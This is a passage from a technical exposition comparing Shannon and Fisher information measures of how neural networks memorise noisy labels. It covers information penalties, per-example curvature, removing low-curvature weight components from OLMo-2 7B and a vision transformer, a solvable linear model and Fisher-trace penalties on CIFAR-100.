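Naganuma and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Gastpar and colleagues that when a model has far more weights than training examples, no bound computed from the training data alone can be tight for every learning algorithm and every data distribution. A measure based on F can therefore be reliable only for particular combinations of algorithm and data, which experiments have to identify.

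## What the two measures say about memorised examples

Memorised examples allow a more direct comparison of Shannon's and Fisher's measures than the generalisation gap does. An experimenter who puts wrong labels in a training set knows how much a network must store to reproduce them, and can check whether either measure reflects that amount.

### The information in wrong labels

Suppose someone goes through the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 and, with probability 0.1, replaces each one with a random wrong class. Even a person who knows what every photograph shows can't be sure of its training label. They don't know whether the label is wrong or, if it is, which of the nine wrong classes it names. Per photograph, the uncertainty is

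−0.1 log 0.1 − 0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 9 = 0.325 + 0.220 = 0.545 nats.

For 50,000 labels, the total is about 27,200 nats. If a trained network reproduces every label, anyone with the weights and the photographs can recover the labels by running it. The weights must therefore contain at least 27,200 nats about the noise, whatever the architecture or training procedure.

About 16,300 of these nats record which labels are wrong, and 11,000 record what the wrong labels are. Each wrong label takes 5.4 nats to store, more than twice the 2.3 nats per label in a fully random dataset, which has no exceptions to mark.

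*Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights* (Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues, 2020) extends this argument to networks that reproduce only some of the labels. On MNIST with 80% of the labels wrong, a network mispredicts at least 80% of the training labels if its weights contain no information about the noise, and at least 40.5% if they contain one bit about it per example.

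They also point out that the information needed to fit label noise grows in proportion to N, so more data doesn't improve Xu and Raginsky's bound on the generalisation gap. At 0.545 nats per example, the bound is at least 52 percentage points for any N. The true gap can be smaller. Bernstein and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels until it fitted all of them, and it classified 73.4% of the test photographs correctly. If the test labels contained the same noise, its accuracy would be about 66%, a gap of 34 points.

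### Training with a penalty on stored information

If memorising noise takes this much information, a penalty on the information in the weights should prevent it. In Achille and Soatto's random-label experiment, a network abruptly stopped fitting the labels as the penalty's coefficient β rose towards 1. In theory, this threshold doesn't depend on the architecture. When they trained very different networks on 10,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images, each stopped fitting the labels at a similar value of β, slightly below 1.

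They also measured how much the information in the weights increased as they randomised more of the labels. Fully random labels added about 3 nats per example, more than the 2.30 nats needed to record one of ten classes. If storing a label takes 3 nats and reduces the loss by 2.30 nats, memorising stops being worthwhile above β = 0.77, which may be why the switch came a little early. Only the increase is meaningful, because their measure contains an arbitrary constant.

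With real labels, the network fitted the data without much overfitting over a wide range of β above 1. Achille and Soatto explain that what a network must learn about the classes stops growing at some point, while the noise keeps growing with N. In a separate test on real labels, making the network larger did not increase its test error beyond a certain level, whereas changing β produced the textbook curve, with high error at both extremes.

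Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues limited the information differently. They train a second network that sees only the inputs and predicts the gradient that the classifier's scores would receive. The classifier learns only from these predicted gradients, so the labels can affect it only through the second network. A penalty on the size of the predicted gradients limits how much label information reaches the classifier. They tried four variants of this method, called LIMIT, on most datasets, and the table gives the test accuracy of the best one.

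| Dataset | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | LIMIT, best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80% | 87.2% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 81.0% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 38.8% | 44.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 44.9% | 60.8% |
| Clothing1M (photographs of clothes) | about 40%, naturally occurring | 68.9% | 71.4% |

The gains are large, but they are only indirect evidence for the theory. If the second network depended only on the inputs, the weights would contain no information about the label noise. But that network learns from the labels and can pass information about them to the weights if it overfits. Adding Gaussian noise to the gradients also limits information, yet on MNIST with 80% wrong labels it gave 85.3% accuracy, slightly worse than ordinary training. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the predicted gradients being better than the real ones on mislabelled images.

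### Sharp for one example, flat on average

Fisher information gives a less straightforward answer, because memorised examples look sharply curved one at a time and flat on average.

Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured how strongly the loss on a single training image curves as its pixels change, averaged over training. In ResNet-18 networks, the images with the highest curvature were mostly unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. Of the 60 highest-curvature images in CIFAR-100, 36 belonged to pairs of duplicates with conflicting labels. When they mislabelled 1% of CIFAR-10, a randomly chosen mislabelled image had higher curvature than a correctly labelled one 97.4% of the time. With 10% mislabelled, this fell to 92.9%, slightly below the 93.4% of an existing method for finding label errors.

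This is curvature with respect to the pixels, so it isn't Fisher information about the weights, but the weights show a similar pattern. *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* reports that mislabelled examples have larger gradients with respect to the weights than correctly labelled ones. In 2021, Harutyunyan and colleagues studied single examples and found that mislabelled ones add more information to the weights.

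However, F is an average over examples. Suppose a yes/no classifier has memorised 50,000 coin-toss labels, and each example's log-odds depend on a direction in weight space that affects no other example. Let the squared gradient of the log-odds in that direction be 100. If the network gives the memorised label probability q, the example's own curvature is 100q(1−q), and F contains 1/50,000 of that. The last column gives the direction's share of the log term in the storage cost, ½ log(1 + s²N·f/β), where f is the direction's curvature in F and β = s = 1.

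| q | Curvature for the example alone | Curvature in F | Log term (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 0.0005 | 1.63 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.00018 | 1.15 |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.000002 | 0.05 |

A direction that all 50,000 examples use, with a curvature of only 0.01 for each, has a curvature of 0.01 in F. That is 20 times the curvature of the sharpest private direction, and the shared direction's log term is 3.11 nats. Ranking directions by curvature in F therefore puts shared structure at the top and memorised details at the bottom.

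Memorised directions add few nats to the description length because the network grows confident, not because each direction belongs to one example. The formula multiplies f by N, which undoes the averaging over examples. At q = 0.999, the log term is 0.05 nats per example and the total, including the norm term, is 0.24 nats. But a coin-toss label contains 0.69 nats, so a network that reproduces all the labels must store 0.69 nats per example.

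The two figures don't contradict each other, because the formula's figure applies to weights with noise added. In each private direction the formula allows noise with a standard deviation of 0.95, which changes the log-odds by about 9.5, but the memorised label's margin is only 6.9. The noisy network would get about 23% of the labels wrong, and its average loss would rise by 1.4 nats per example, about 30 times the 0.045 that the quadratic approximation predicts. The formula underestimates memorised content because it assumes that a flat direction stays flat over a long distance.

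### Removing low-curvature weights from a language model

If memorised content lies in low-curvature directions, deleting those directions might remove it. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) tried this in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, using OLMo-2 7B, an open language model whose training text is public. They collected sequences the model had memorised, meaning that when given 64 tokens of a passage, it reproduced the next 48 exactly.

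To edit a weight matrix W, they did the following:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of text through the model and compute the two K-FAC factors for W, with labels drawn from the model.
2. Rewrite W as a sum of components, one for each pair of eigenvectors of the two factors. The curvature of a component is the product of the two eigenvalues.
3. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they account for 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

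They edited two weight matrices in the fully connected part of each of three layers, out of 32. They compared their method with BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which weights to switch off, and with a method that removes the small singular values of W without using curvature. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, measures how well each model still predicts ordinary text, and lower values are better.

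| Model | Memorised training text reproduced | Memorised quotations reproduced | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Low-curvature components removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |
| Small singular values removed | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |

BalancedSubnet learned from memorised training text but not from the quotations, which is why it did much worse on them. The curvature method did not need examples of what to forget, although Merullo and colleagues used memorised text to choose which layers to edit. The rise in perplexity is equivalent to an extra 0.18 nats of loss per token.

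The last row weakens the case for curvature, because removing small singular values, which requires no data, worked about as well as the curvature method on the 7B model. On the 1B model, curvature did better on the quotations: the model still reproduced 27.7% of them after the curvature method, compared with 39.6% after removing small singular values. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the large singular values may line up with high-curvature directions, but they did not test this directly.

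The edit's side effects are more informative. Merullo and colleagues compared the edited and unedited models on a range of benchmarks.

| Task | Share of the original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the answer in a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Verbatim recitation | 3–16% |

In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit harmed recall of rare facts more than recall of facts that are common in text. Accuracy hardly changed on questions about a country's largest city, but it fell by 78% relative to the original on questions about who runs a particular company.

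Low curvature in F therefore seems to identify weights that few inputs use, and memorised passages are only some of what those weights store. A model uses the rule for adding 80 and 160 only when it adds, so the rule may have little curvature on average even if the model has learned a general method. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that the low-curvature directions could contain precise, sophisticated structure. They also expect some of the deleted text to resurface after further training.

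They ran the same test on a vision transformer with 86 million weights, trained on ImageNet with 10% random labels. Before the edit, the network gave the random label for 81.6% of the mislabelled training images. Removing low-curvature components from its first and last layers reduced this to 3.5%, and the network then gave the correct label for 66.5% of those images. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, compared with 77.2% for a network they trained without the random labels. Removing small singular values suppressed the random labels equally well but raised accuracy on new images only to 67.8%, so curvature had a clear advantage here, unlike in the 7B language model.

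### Exact Fisher matrices in a small network

In October 2026 Bernstein and colleagues ran a similar test using the exact F for each layer of ResNet-20. This avoids K-FAC's distortions. They added 500 randomly labelled images of Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 training set and trained the network until it fitted every example. Then they projected one layer's weights onto the k eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues, leaving the other layers unchanged.

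In the first layer, about 45 eigenvectors were enough for nearly full accuracy on real photographs in both the training and test sets. With the same 45, the network classified fewer than 30% of the noise images correctly. That is still well above the 10% expected from guessing, so the projection removed much of the memorised content but not all. The first layer of a standard ResNet-20 has 432 weights, so 45 eigenvectors span about a tenth of its dimensions.

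In the last layer, by contrast, accuracy on training photographs, test photographs and noise images rose together as k grew, and about 5% of the directions were enough for nearly full accuracy. By that point in the network, a memorised noise image and a real photograph of the same class apparently have similar representations, so the last layer has no separate directions for them.

Merullo and colleagues edited late layers of the language model, and the first and last layers of the vision transformer. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, traced the training of the Pythia language models and found that the lower layers were most involved in memorising and forgetting. These results are hard to combine, because the layer where an edit separates memorised content most cleanly is not necessarily the one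 that stores most of it.

Mislabelled photographs were harder to separate than noise images. In the network with 10% wrong labels, the choice of images used to compute F mattered even more for all layers together than for one late layer. The top directions were mostly unrelated to the wrong labels when F came from correctly labelled images only, but this separation disappeared when F included the mislabelled ones. This limits the method's practical use, since anyone who knew which labels were wrong could retrain without them.

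Bernstein and colleagues looked for the cause by measuring how much each image contributes to each eigenvector of the first layer's F. Real photographs contributed most to the top eigenvectors and noise images to the bottom ones, as the averaging argument predicts. But correctly labelled and mislabelled photographs contributed in the same ratio throughout the spectrum. This makes sense because the formula for F doesn't contain the training labels, and a mislabelled photograph of a cat has the same edges and colours as a correctly labelled one.

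Another of their tests suggests that memorised examples don't always have their own private directions. They computed F for one image at a time and removed its top nine eigenvectors from the weights. Doing this for a noise image reduced accuracy on the noise images as a whole from 100% to 75.6%, but accuracy on test photographs only from 84.3% to 83.4%, so the noise images evidently share directions with one another. Mislabelled photographs came closer to having private directions, since removing one image's directions left accuracy on the planted labels of the others at 99.8%.

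The choice of layer also mattered in their small three-block transformers. Keeping only the high-Fisher directions of the second block's fully connected layer recovered about half of the lost performance on new tasks. The same projection in any other part of the network made performance worse on both new and memorised tasks.

### A linear model of the effect

Bernstein and colleagues reproduce the effect in a model simple enough to solve. Each input has r informative features, which determine the label, and d "barcode" features, which are independent Gaussian numbers of variance 1 and unrelated to the label. The labels are signs multiplied by fixed sizes, and some of the signs in the training labels are flipped at random.

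Least squares fitted to n examples uses both kinds of feature. The barcode features happen to correlate slightly with the flips in a finite sample, so the fit gives them non-zero weights. On new inputs, these weights only add error. Setting them to zero after training lowers the expected squared error on correct labels by

V · d/(n − r − d − 1),

where V is the total variance of the label noise and n − r must exceed d + 1. If there is one label of size 1 and a flip probability of 0.1, V is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. With n = 1000 and r = 1, the formula gives the following.

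| Barcode features (d) | Share of the label noise fitted in training | Error removed by deleting them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.04 |
| 500 | 50% | 0.36 |
| 900 | 90% | 3.31 |

An error of about 0.04 remains, because the flips have also shrunk the weight on the informative feature from 1 to 0.8.

For a linear model with squared error, F is the covariance of the features, so a low-curvature direction is one in which the inputs vary little. Deleting such directions works if the informative features vary much more than the barcode. If the variance of an informative feature is below 1 + √(d/(n − r)), which is 1.71 for d = 500, its direction mixes with the barcode directions, and the projection removes useful structure along with the noise. In that case, it is best to keep every direction when few labels are flipped and only some of them when many are. Merullo and colleagues' results on arithmetic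 could be an example of this mixing.

ResNet-20 reproduced all the wrong labels, but the model can never do so because the formula requires fewer weights than examples.

### Why a Fisher penalty slows memorisation

Deleting the low-curvature directions of a trained network removes memorised content. Penalising the trace of F during training also reduces memorisation, although one would expect this penalty to act on high curvature. *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* tested the penalty on CIFAR-100 with 25% or 50% of the training labels randomised, and compared it with mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. The table gives test accuracy at the epoch with the best validation score.

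| Network | Random labels | No penalty | Fisher penalty | Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 25% | 41.7% | 60.2% | 52.3% |
| VGG-11 | 50% | 30.1% | 51.3% | 39.2% |
| ResNet-52 | 25% | 53.3% | 58.3% | 61.6% |
| ResNet-52 | 50% | 43.4% | 48.0% | 51.7% |

The penalty slowed learning on all examples, but more on the mislabelled ones. Networks trained with the penalty had fitted fewer of the wrong labels than networks trained without it when both had the same training accuracy on clean examples. Mislabelled examples had larger gradients than clean ones, and a stronger penalty reduced the difference.

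The two findings are consistent because the trace ignores direction. In the example with 50,000 coin-toss labels, no eigenvalue of F exceeds 0.0005 when q = 0.5, but the 50,000 eigenvalues add up to a trace of 25. Every sharply curved example adds its full share to the trace, even if no other example uses the same direction. A ranking by eigenvalue puts directions used by only one example last. A penalty on the trace can therefore act strongly on memorised examples even though each of their directions looks flat in F.

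Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, trained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly but memorised no particular string needs 20.9 bits to encode each one, so a shorter code for training strings is a sign of memorisation. Early in training, the code lengths for training strings and unseen strings fell together towards 20.9 bits. Later, and only in the larger models, the code lengths for training strings dropped below 20.9 bits while those for unseen strings rose again.

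If image classifiers learn in a similar order, the network is confident on the clean examples while it is still learning the mislabelled ones. The factor q(1−q) is 0.0099 for an example with q = 0.99 and 0.25 for one with q = 0.5, so at equal gradients the half-learned example adds about 25 times as much to the trace. During this phase the penalty acts mainly on memorisation. Once the network has memorised the coin-toss labels to q = 0.999, the trace falls from 25 to 0.1, leaving little to penalise.
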